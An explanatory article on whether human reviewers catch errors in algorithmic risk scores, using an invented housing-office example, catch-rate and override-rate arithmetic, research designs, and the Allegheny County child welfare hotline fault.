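# Do people catch the mistakes of algorithmic scores? Evidence on human review, overrides and the disclosure of errors

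## What it means for a person to check an algorithmic score

Many public agencies, courts, hospitals and companies use statistical models to score cases. A score is a number or risk band that an algorithm gives a case to inform a person's decision. Often a caseworker, judge or doctor weighs the score with whatever else they know, then decides.

Organisations have a person check a model's scores partly because models make mistakes, and they expect the person to notice. In some fields this is also a legal requirement. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. How much protection this gives depends on whether people catch wrong scores, what makes them defer to a score or override it, and whether organisations disclose wrong scores once they are discovered. Answering any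 of these questions requires knowing what counts as a wrong score and what the reviewer could have known at the time.

### One case, from record to decision

In an invented city, the housing office tries to reach households before they lose their homes. It gets a call about a family, the Marshes, who are two months behind on rent, have had one eviction notice in the past year, and have stayed in a shelter twice. Software pulls these three facts from the city's databases, and a model uses them to estimate the probability that the family will enter a shelter within twelve months.

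The model here is a logistic regression, a common and fairly simple kind of statistical model. Analysts chose its weights so that they fitted the histories of several thousand earlier households. It first adds up the weighted inputs:

z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (shelter stays) + 0.5 × (months of arrears) + 0.6 × (eviction notices)

and then converts the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). For the Marshes z comes to 0.2 and p to about 55%.

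Staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the 55%. The office ranked its past households by risk and divided them into twenty equal groups, and the score is the group the new case falls into. The Marshes score 19. The office has set a threshold of 16, so staff see a recommendation for a home visit within a week if the score is 16 or above, and for a leaflet if it is lower. Dana, the caseworker who took the call, sees the score and the recommendation, can open the family's file, and decides what to do.

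Now suppose that the query to the shelter database fails and returns a zero. The sum drops to −1.4, the probability to about 20% and the score to 12, so Dana's screen recommends a leaflet. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes the *assessed score* from the *shown score*. The assessed score is the one the model would give if it ran as designed on correct inputs, here 19. The shown score is the one the decision-maker saw, here 12.

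The failed query is only one possible source of error. A clerk may have entered the shelter stays in another family's record. A programmer may have copied one of the weights incorrectly. The earlier households may date from a time when rents were lower, so that two months of arrears meant something different. The threshold may be too high to include the people the office wanted to reach, which is a policy mistake that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Dana may also misread the screen, or have eleven calls waiting and no time to open the file.

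### Faults and model errors

A *fault* is a technical error in inputs, code or formulas that makes the shown score differ from the assessed score. Inputs can be missing, as at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where database queries wrongly returned zeros. Formulas can also be wrong. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), reported three defects in the software behind OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, in the trade publication Security Management, someone had swapped formulas. A programmer can also make a coding mistake, such as dividing the arrears by twelve after mistaking a monthly figure for a yearly one.

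A *model error* is a score that the software computed as designed but that predicts the case wrongly. Suppose a family with no arrears, notices or shelter stays correctly gets a low score of 2. A month later the main earner dies, and by autumn the family is in a shelter. The prediction was wrong, but the software has no fault for a programmer to fix.

A fault is judged against the model as designed, and a model error against what later happened. These standards can give different results for the same case. If a relative takes the Marshes in and they never need a shelter, the faulty score of 12 will look like the better forecast in hindsight, although nobody should want to keep the broken query. A fault may also leave a particular decision unchanged. If the query had missed only one of the two shelter stays, the Marshes' probability would have been about 35% and their score perhaps 17, still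 above the threshold, and Dana's screen would still have recommended a visit.

The difference affects what one can fairly ask of a reviewer. The Marshes' two shelter stays have already happened, and they are recorded in a file that Dana can open. She could find the mistake by comparing the file with the inputs, or suspect one because 12 seems wrong for such a family. She has no similar way to check whether a forecast will come true. If the model is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred households given a probability of 20% will enter a shelter, and if it has also used its inputs well, nothing in those inputs identifies the twenty. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the truth at the time, from prognostic tasks, where some uncertainty remains whoever makes the prediction.

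This distinction is harder to draw in an actual office. Dana may know things that aren't in any database. For example, the caller may have mentioned that Mr Marsh lost his job yesterday. That would be a good reason to expect more trouble than the score implies, and acting on such information is much of a human reviewer's job. But she would then be making a better forecast without having seen the original one fail.

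A wrong input can go unnoticed even when the correct one is recorded elsewhere. A score of "12" alone on the screen doesn't show that a shelter stay is missing from the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs beside the score might have led the Allegheny workers to detect the fault in their scores. They also recognize that staff might trust the summary and stop opening the original records.

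### Following a score and overriding it

An *override* is a decision that departs from the score's recommendation. It is a *corrective override* if the recommendation was wrong. Reviewers may override a score they trust, because risk is usually one consideration among several. For example, Dana may reasonably skip the visit to a family with a score of 18 because a colleague was there on Monday.

A person who follows a wrong recommendation makes one of two errors. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a case because the system did not flag it, as when the Marshes get a leaflet. A *commission error* is acting on a case because the system wrongly flagged it. If another family's eviction notices end up in the Joneses' record and push their score to 19, Dana may send them a visitor they do not need. The terms come from research on automated aids in aviation and similar work. Skitka, in *Automation*,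 a report to NASA, treats both errors as products of *automation bias*, which means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the bias similarly, as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

The word "available" matters in that definition. If the clerk's typing error had removed the shelter stays from every record Dana could consult, and nobody had mentioned them on the phone, her decision to send a leaflet would be an omission error but not a sign of bias. For cases where the evidence was available, Skitka considers two explanations of commission errors. People may act before looking for anything to check the automated advice against, or they may notice contrary information and give it less weight. An office would want to know which is happening, because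 a caseworker who never opens files may need more time, while one who opens them and still believes the screen needs a different kind of help.

*Algorithm aversion* means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it is more accurate than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a drive to work to illustrate how people forgive a mistake more easily in themselves than in an algorithm. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late will shrug it off. If a satellite navigation device had suggested the same detour, many drivers would be reluctant to rely on it the next time. Some writers use the term more broadly, for any rejection of algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgement.

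Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, whose subject is military decision aids, sort responses to advice by whether the advice was right and whether the person took it. In the housing office the same scheme looks like this:

| | Dana follows the recommendation | Dana overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation wrong** | Omission or commission error | Corrective override |
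| **Recommendation right** | Correct use | Needless override |

Kahn and colleagues call following incorrect advice "automation bias" and rejecting correct advice "algorithm aversion". These labels are convenient for counting, but they suggest motives, and the counts record only what people did. A reviewer may reject good advice because of a misleading remark on the phone, not because of any feelings about algorithms. Kahn and colleagues applied the labels only to the rounds of their aircraft-recognition task in which participants could have checked the answer by eye.

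Automation bias makes people follow algorithms too much and algorithm aversion makes them follow algorithms too little, so a measure against one can worsen the other. If the head of the housing office tells staff to be more sceptical of the score, they may send more visitors to families like the Marshes, but also ignore more correct scores. Ignoring correct scores can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

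De-Arteaga and colleagues describe automation bias and aversion as the ends of a spectrum. This seems right for one person facing one kind of case, since nobody can both over-follow and under-follow the same recommendation. Kahn and colleagues add that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person without the bias isn't necessarily averse and may simply use the tool well. An office, though, has many people and many kinds of case. Dana may have watched the model miss a family last winter and disregarded it ever since, while a colleague who joined in the spring follows it on every call. One reviewer may even show both tendencies. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnostic tasks and research on aversion mostly forecasts, and a risk score involves both. A caseworker can trust the inputs without checking them, even though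 checking would help there, and still dismiss the forecast, which on average may be better than her own.

### Correcting a case and detecting a fault

Suppose the caller tells Dana about the two shelter stays, and she sends a visitor despite the score of 12. The Marshes get the right decision, but the query is still broken and will return a zero for the next family as well.

Whether anyone finds out depends on what Dana noticed. She may have decided during the call and barely glanced at the screen. She may have thought 12 was rather low and put it down to the limits of statistics. Even if she opens the file and is puzzled, one odd score is weak evidence of a fault. It could just as well be a model error, or the reasonable result of weights she has never seen. In each of these situations, the case record will show a score of 12 and an approved visit.

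Research on hospital nurses offers a useful comparison, though it did not involve algorithms. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, describe a night nurse who ran out of clean linen and took some from another ward. They call this first-order problem solving, in which the worker gets past the obstacle without addressing its cause. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause, and they count simply telling the responsible department. The nurse's workaround takes time and also leaves the people who run the linen supply unaware that it failed. Dana's position is harder in one respect, because the nurse knew that the linen was missing, while a reviewer can work around a wrong score without knowing that it is wrong.

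Gaube and colleagues put the two jobs in different layers of an organisation. In real-time oversight, a person can stop, change or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people monitor how the system behaves over many cases, which leads to repairs, retraining or redesign. One person can do both, but the jobs need different information, and some signals appear only in the aggregate. In the invented city, the share of families with no recorded shelter stay might jump from 70% to 100% on the morning after a software update. An analyst with a chart of the inputs could see that within a day, while Dana, who handles a dozen calls a shift, might still not have noticed after a month.

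A chart won't show a jump if the fault has been there since the system went live, as with the OxRec defects, which the Dutch inspectorate dates to the tool's introduction in 2018. To find such a fault, somebody has to recompute scores from the original records and the published formula, or a reviewer has to report that the numbers look wrong. Good reviewers can make it less likely that anybody looks for the fault. If Dana and her colleagues regularly send visitors to families whose scores the broken query has lowered, few of those families will have cause to complain, and managers will see no reason in the office's results to inspect the query.

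The framework of Gaube and colleagues allows for this by letting a front-line reviewer flag problems to the people who maintain the system. The housing office would need a field on the screen where Dana can write why she departed from the score, and someone to read the entries together and notice how many mention shelter stays.

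## How to measure whether reviewers catch wrong scores

Suppose the head of the housing office wants to know whether her caseworkers notice wrong scores. She could count their overrides, but a caseworker who often departs from the score may be correcting mistakes or making new ones. To tell these apart she needs three rates:

- *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong (an ordinary variable here, unrelated to the constant in the logistic formula);
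- *c*, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override;
- *f*, the false override rate, which is the share of right recommendations that reviewers override.

She also has to decide whether "wrong" means faults or model errors, since the same caseworkers may catch many of one and few of the other.

### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 5% of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers override 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The only possible decisions are a visit and a leaflet, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

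| | Reviewers follow | Reviewers override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation wrong** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Recommendation right** | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Reviewers catch 30 of the 50 errors, which looks respectable, but they also overturn 190 right recommendations. In all, 210 decisions are wrong: reviewers missed 20 errors and introduced 190. If everyone had simply followed the score, 50 would have been wrong. The share of overrides that are corrective is

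ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

which here is 30 out of 220, or about 14%.

With review, the share of wrong decisions is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, the errors that reviewers leave in place plus those they add. Without review it is e. Review therefore reduces errors only if e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f is less than e, which simplifies to ec > (1 − e)f, or

c / f > (1 − e) / e

When e is 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The reviewers in the example are three times as likely. If they still caught 60% of the errors, they could overturn only 30 of the 950 right recommendations, about 3%, before adding more errors than they removed. Even reviewers who caught every error would do harm if f, the share of right recommendations they overturned, were above 5.3%.

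The same condition holds exactly when more than half of all overrides are corrective. A manager can therefore test it by checking a random sample of overrides, without knowing e.

Whether overrides help depends on how accurate the score is. If 30% of the recommendations were wrong, the break-even ratio would be about 2.3, and the same reviewers would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 300 to 260. Reviewers who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones have c equal to f, so their overrides help only if more than half of the recommendations are wrong. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that such users may do worse with a good aid than without it if they follow its advice selectively.

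### When one mistake is worse than the other

The count above treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place costs A, and overturning a right one costs B, the condition becomes

c / f > ((1 − e) / e) × (B / A)

In the housing office, the harm from a reviewer's mistake depends on what the screen recommends. Suppose that failing to visit a family in need does 20 times as much harm as a needless visit, and that 5% of leaflet recommendations and 5% of visit recommendations are wrong. When the screen recommends a leaflet, leaving an error in place is worse than adding a needless visit, so c/f has to exceed only 19/20, and reviewers with a ratio of three do well. When the screen recommends a visit, the worse mistake is to cancel one that a family needed, and c/f would have to exceed 380. The office should probably let these caseworkers add visits freely but not cancel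 them on their own.

People may disagree about the figure of 20. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) don't assume a single cost ratio. They test at which ratios the evidence supports giving a judge the score, at which it supports withholding the score, and at which it is inconclusive.

### Telling errors apart and deciding to act

Telling reviewers to override only when they are sure would lower f, but it would lower c too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of wrong outputs as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their *threshold* (how much evidence they require before they act). According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction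 with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on the person's sensitivity, how common the problem is and how bad each possible mistake would be.

The usual model assumes that the strength of the reviewer's impression follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. A catch rate (c) of 60% and a false override rate (f) of 20% then put the centres of the curves about 1.1 standard deviations apart. If reviewers with this sensitivity became cautious enough to lower f to 1%, they would catch only about 11% of the errors, and c/f would be only 11. To raise c/f above 19, they would have to override fewer than 0.2% of right recommendations, and would then catch fewer than 4% of the wrong ones. Caution would prevent most of the damage mainly because they would hardly override anything. To do much better than the score alone, these reviewers would need to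 distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones more accurately, and that may depend on the office as much as on them. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely before they ask whether the overseer can detect them.

This is why a fall in the number of errors that reviewers miss isn't enough to show that a reform has worked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of three interventions for users of language models. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some configurations, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An overall measure of appropriate reliance can also mislead, because it can rise even when people catch no more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations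 raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the improvement had to come from people following right advice more often.

### What researchers usually report

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Thirteen reported over-reliance, which corresponds to 1 − c, but only eight reported under-reliance, which corresponds to f. Without f, a reader cannot tell whether the overrides did more good than harm.

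Some common measures leave out correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of final decisions that match the system's advice, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The reviewers in the thousand-case example have an agreement fraction of 78%, but so would reviewers who overrode 220 cases chosen at random.

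Two newer measures also use the person's first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the system's answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. Both are useful for studying persuasion, but relative self-reliance can make oversight look better than it is. Suppose a score is wrong in 50 cases and the reviewer's first answer is also wrong in 20 of them. If she keeps her correct answer in 24 of the other 30 and never changes her mind in the 20, her relative self-reliance is 80% (24 of 30), but her catch rate is 48% (24 of 50). Relative self-reliance leaves out the 20 cases in which she and the software make the same mistake, although an overseer is supposed to catch those too.

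Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a more basic objection to grading each acceptance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Following advice that has a 90% chance of being right can be a sound decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that someone takes the system's recommendation when it differs from their own. They divide lost performance into a *reliance loss*, from taking the advice too often or too rarely, and a *discrimination loss*, from taking it in the wrong cases.

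The thousand cases roughly illustrate this. Only 50 of the thousand recommendations were wrong, but reviewers overrode 220, so even if they had chosen the best cases to override, they would have overturned 170 right ones. Overriding too often accounts for those 170 wrong decisions, and choosing the wrong cases accounts for the other 40. This comparison assumes a reviewer who knows about every error. Guo and colleagues use a fairer benchmark, the best that a rational person could do with the information available. They also ask whether the person and the system together do better than the better of the two alone. In the thousand cases, the person and the system together do not.

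### Numerical advice

When the advice is a number, people often move part of the way towards it, and there is no clear override to count. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the housing office showed probabilities instead of bands. After the phone call, Dana puts the Marshes' risk at 35%. The screen shows the correct 55%, and she settles on 43%. She has moved 8 of the 20 points towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so those cases yield no weight. A similar problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a pilot in which none of the ten students changed a first decision that the advice confirmed. The main experiment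 therefore gave participants advice only when it contradicted their first decision.

Now suppose the query had failed and the screen had shown 20%. If Dana had gone from 35% to 29%, she would have moved 6 of the 15 points, again a weight of 0.4. The advice took her closer to the correct score in the first case and further from it in the second. An average weight of 0.4 therefore can't show whether she checks anything. The test is whether she gives less weight to wrong advice than to right advice.

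Reviewers may discount wrong scores more than right ones without recognizing the errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people use good advice more than bad, but also that they discount advice far from their own opinion. Wrong scores are often far from what a sensible caseworker expects, so she may discount them only because of that distance, and would treat a surprising but correct score the same way. A fair test compares right and wrong scores that are similarly far from the reviewer's first estimate.

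### Reviewers who ignore the score

Suppose a caseworker never looks at the score, and her own judgement is right in 75% of cases, whether or not the score is right. The office's records will show her overriding 75% of wrong recommendations and 25% of right ones. She will appear to catch a larger share of wrong recommendations than her colleagues who read the score, even though she never checked one.

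To measure how a score changes reviewers' decisions, researchers need to know what the same kind of people would have decided without it. Suppose the reviewers in the thousand-case example would have had this caseworker's rates without a score. They would have made 250 wrong decisions instead of 210, so the score helped them overall. But in the 50 cases with a wrong recommendation, the score misled them, raising the number of wrong decisions from about 12 to 20, which their catch rate of 60% doesn't show.

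In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of cases. The assessment scores an arrestee's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and leads to a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. Judges departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the 948 hearings where they saw the assessment, and their decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 hearings where they did not see it. Most of the disagreement in the first group would probably have occurred without the assessment, so the override rate alone does not show how often judges were correcting the tool.

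A no-score group can show whether a score makes people more accurate, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran online experiments in which people predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants and loan applicants, some with a risk score and some without. The score made people more accurate in almost every condition. In all but one condition, however, they did not vary how much they relied on it according to how well it performed.

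### Four ways to study reviewers

Researchers and managers have used four main designs, which differ first of all in how anyone knows that a score was wrong.

| Design | How one knows that a score was wrong | What the design can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The experimenter made it wrong | c and f under known conditions |
| Natural fault with later recalculation | The recomputed score differs from the shown score | What staff did with faulty scores in real work |
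| Random assignment to see the score | Nobody needs to label single scores | The effect of showing the score on decisions |
| Audit of override logs | A second reviewer or a later outcome contradicts it | How often, where and for what stated reasons staff depart from the score |

*Planted errors* give the cleanest figures for c and f, but the results may not carry over to an office. Experimenters often plant many errors to have enough to analyse. If half the recommendations in the thousand-case example were wrong, reviewers with the same c and f would reduce wrong decisions from 500 to 300, and 75% of their overrides would be corrective. An experimenter could report this as a success, even though the same reviewers would quadruple the number of wrong decisions in an office with 5% errors. Real reviewers who rarely meet an error may also stop looking for them. Raees and Papangelis also found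 that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople, and about seven only simulated the AI system. A manager who plants errors in a live office tests the actual reviewers, but has to intercept each case before anyone acts on it. The manager should also make sure that the file contains evidence against the score, because otherwise a low catch rate only shows that the reviewers could not have known it was wrong.

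*Natural faults* involve real staff and real cases. For example, after Allegheny County discovered a fault in its hotline's scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues recomputed the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. In the housing office, researchers would take all the families shown with a score of 12 and ask whether caseworkers visited those who should have had a 19 more often than those whose 12 was correct. If so, the caseworkers were responding to something besides the score, though perhaps only to the phone call. Decisions made before the tool was introduced can help to separate the influence of the call from that of the score, if the office and its cases have not changed much.

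Some mismatches between the shown and recalculated scores are not faults. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that information about the adults in a case can change, so the person listed as the perpetrator at the time of the call may not be the one listed later. Most of the Allegheny scores were also correct or nearly correct, which leaves fewer cases that test whether staff catch wrong scores. Faults also do not affect families at random. A broken shelter query affects only families who have stayed in shelters, and caseworkers may know those families better than most.

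*Random assignment* is the best way to measure the effect of showing a score. It is less suited to measuring how people handle wrong scores, because there may be few of them. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a trial the size of Dane County's has fewer than 50 wrong ones in each group, and a large change in how people handle them would hardly affect the average. People who see the score in some cases may also learn its patterns and apply them to cases where they don't see it, which would make the groups more alike. An office that had randomised access to a score and later discovered a fault in it could combine the two designs by comparing how the groups treated the affected cases.

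*Override logs* are easy to get, since the office already has them, and they cover every case. They help auditors find patterns, such as a run of entries that mention shelter stays. But a log marks only the cases where reviewers departed from the recommendation. Errors that everybody followed look like routine agreement, so an auditor who reads only the overrides cannot calculate a catch rate. The auditor should also sample followed recommendations and ask a second reviewer to judge each case before seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. Averages across staff may also hide differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, mentions research in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

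### Outcomes that nobody observes

Auditors often can't judge forecasts by later events because many of the outcomes are never observed. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which researchers call *selective labels* and in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem is also common outside the courts. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate.

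This makes overrides especially hard to grade. If Dana sends a leaflet to a family with a score of 18 and the family ends up in a shelter, her mistake is visible. If she visits a family with a score of 12 and they keep their home, the visit may have saved them or been unnecessary, and the records look the same either way. An audit that counted every such visit as a needless override would penalise the caseworkers whose visits worked.

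Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known can give wrong answers, because a judge may have released one defendant and detained another with an identical record over something that came up in the hearing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information compounds the problem of missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when there is no unrecorded information. For instance, if judges detain everyone of a certain kind, there are no released people of that kind to learn from. The paper suggests using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps when training a model, but that would be circular in a study of whether the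 same experts decide well.

Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose arrestees are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges see scores for only one group. About the same number of people in each group, N, would stay out of trouble if released without bail, though nobody knows N. Judges without scores release 600 of these people without bail, and judges with scores release 630. The numbers who face bail needlessly are then N − 600 and N − 630, so 30 fewer people face it when judges see scores, whatever N is. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires that arrestees do not know whether the judge saw a score, since that knowledge might change how they behave. In Dane County, they found that the assessment did not significantly improve judges' decisions.

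The method estimates the difference between judges with and without the score, but not how many decisions either group got wrong. It is also harder to estimate how the tool would have done alone, because no cases in the trial were decided without a judge. *Better Together?* (2025), on a field experiment in child protection, likewise observed the results of staff with and without an algorithm but had to estimate the results of the algorithm alone. For Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range. Among the hearings where judges saw the assessment, the uncertainty came from 70 cases in which the tool recommended release without a deposit and the judge required bail. The range can be found by assuming first that all 70 people would have behaved well, then that none would have, and it can be narrowed using the hearings where judges did not see the assessment. With both kinds of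 mistake counted equally, the tool alone did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

Checking only whether a score was faulty avoids this uncertainty, because the housing office can recompute the score without knowing what happened to the family.

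## The Allegheny County hotline, where a fault showed workers wrong scores

Researchers have compared the scores shown to workers with recalculated scores for thousands of real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. People call the county's child welfare hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The worker who takes the call recommends either screening the case in, which means sending an investigator to the family, or screening it out. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them decide. Until February 2019 the tool often showed them a wrong score, and they did not know it was wrong.

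### The score and the flag

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate certain calls, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse. Most other calls concern neglect, and the county can decide whether to investigate those. The worker listens to the caller, can look up the children and adults in the county's databases, and enters the details of the referral (the county's term for a reported case). The score appears only after the worker has entered these details. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) puts the average time for a call at 25 to 35 minutes, including the report to a supervisor.

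The databases hold hundreds of items about a family, from earlier referrals to criminal records, and the tool condenses them into one number. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that before 2016 workers had little guidance on how to weigh these items, and the county could not tell whether a worker had looked at them.

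The tool uses two models, which analysts trained on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. For each child, one model estimates the probability of placement outside the home and the other the probability of a further referral. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, as in the invented housing office, and displays only the highest score across both models and all the children. Suppose a call concerns two sisters. The elder scores 9 for placement and 16 for re-referral, and the younger scores 14 and 11. The worker sees 16 but isn't told which child or model it came from.

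If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool also displays a flag that reads "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still recommend screening the case out, but a supervisor has to approve. A re-referral score of 19 does not produce a flag by itself. In 2016 and 2017, the tool showed only a number for cases without a flag, and the worker decided what to do about it. A catch rate in the strict sense therefore exists only for wrong flags, because an unflagged score, such as 13, comes with no particular recommendation.

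### Zeros in place of records

The tool fetched its inputs from the databases while the worker was handling the call. Some of these live queries wrongly returned zeros, including for inputs about a family's history with child welfare services. The correct records remained in the databases, where workers could open them. After the county found the fault, analysts recalculated the scores from corrected inputs. For the 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017 that De-Arteaga and colleagues examined in a second paper on the fault, published in 2022, the comparison came out as follows:

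| | No flag, correctly | Flag shown wrongly | Flag missing wrongly | Flag shown correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shown score too low** | 3,820 | 1 | 1,682 | 333 | 5,836 |
| **Shown score correct** | 1,730 | 7 | 223 | 498 | 2,458 |
| **Shown score too high** | 2,506 | 33 | 53 | 60 | 2,652 |
| **Total** | 8,056 | 41 | 1,958 | 891 | 10,946 |

Only 22% of the scores were exactly right, but most of the errors were small. About 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Scores were too low more than twice as often as they were too high, probably because most of the lost records would have added to the score. A zero in place of a missing input can also raise a score, if the input would have lowered it. Some of the mismatches have another cause, since the people listed in a case, and their roles, can change after the call.

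The fault affected the flags more than the scores. The tool should have flagged 2,849 of these referrals but failed to flag 1,958 of them, or 69%. In 223 of those cases the number on the screen was correct and only the flag was missing, presumably because the number came from a high re-referral score while the fault had pushed the placement score below 18. The tool very rarely flagged a referral that it should not have. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the county's data about how workers handled missing warnings, but very little about how they handled false alarms.

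### The 2020 study

De-Arteaga and colleagues first analysed the fault in 2020, using calls from the nineteen months before the tool's launch and the seventeen months after it. They left out the 7.5% of referrals for which the tool had too little information to show a score, the 19% that the county had to investigate by law, and then 19% of the remainder, which involved families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children.

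They first checked whether workers used the tool at all. Workers screened in around 45% of cases both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But workers chose different cases after the launch. Of those that deserved a flag according to the assessed score, workers screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

The researchers then compared cases with similar shown scores. When the shown score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the underestimated cases, whose assessed score was higher than the one shown, but only about 30% of the others. Of the cases screened in from this band, investigators later opened more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers even screened in about 30% of the cases with the lowest shown scores. They treated overestimated cases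 much like correctly scored ones, except in the highest band, where they screened in fewer of the overestimated cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded from these results that workers seemed able to recognise when a score was too low. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that workers used information other than the score on the screen. Suppose two families are both shown with a score of 13. The first family's assessed score is also 13, but the second's is 18 because the queries missed two earlier investigations. The caller is likely to have more to report about the second family, and its file is longer, so a worker who saw no score would also investigate it more often. The same applies to the paper's finding that decisions followed the assessed score more closely than the shown one, even though nobody at the hotline had seen the assessed score. The assessed score summarises the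 family's records better, so it will better match the decisions of anyone who reads those records or hears about their contents from the caller.

The result for flags is weaker still. Workers screened in 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the tool had flagged wrongly. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that workers were more willing to override a wrong flag. But if the 2020 data contained about as many wrong flags as the table above, the 57% is based on about 41 cases and its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 72%, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

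### The 2022 reanalysis

The second paper, with Fogliato as first author, has nearly the same title as the first and relies on regression. It covers 23,626 referrals, 12,680 from before the tool's launch and 10,946 from after it. The total is about twice the 2020 count, but that count included only referrals with a shown score, all of which came after the launch, so the two sets of post-launch referrals are close in size.

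The screen-in rates are harder to reconcile. The 2020 paper gives about 45% both before and after the launch, while the 2022 paper gives 63% before and 57% after. The two papers describe almost the same exclusions, and counting children instead of referrals would not explain the gap either. In the larger data set of Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county screened in 44% of discretionary referrals. The screened-in referrals averaged 2.41 children, against 2.27 for all discretionary referrals, so counting by child would raise the rate only to about 47%. Cheng and Chouldechova, who used an overlapping period, found 43%. The selection of cases or the coding of decisions must have changed between the papers, and the 2022 paper does not explain how. It may have differed in its treatment of "field screens", a third option in which staff assess the family before anyone decides whether to investigate.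 It is therefore safer to compare rates within each paper than between the two.

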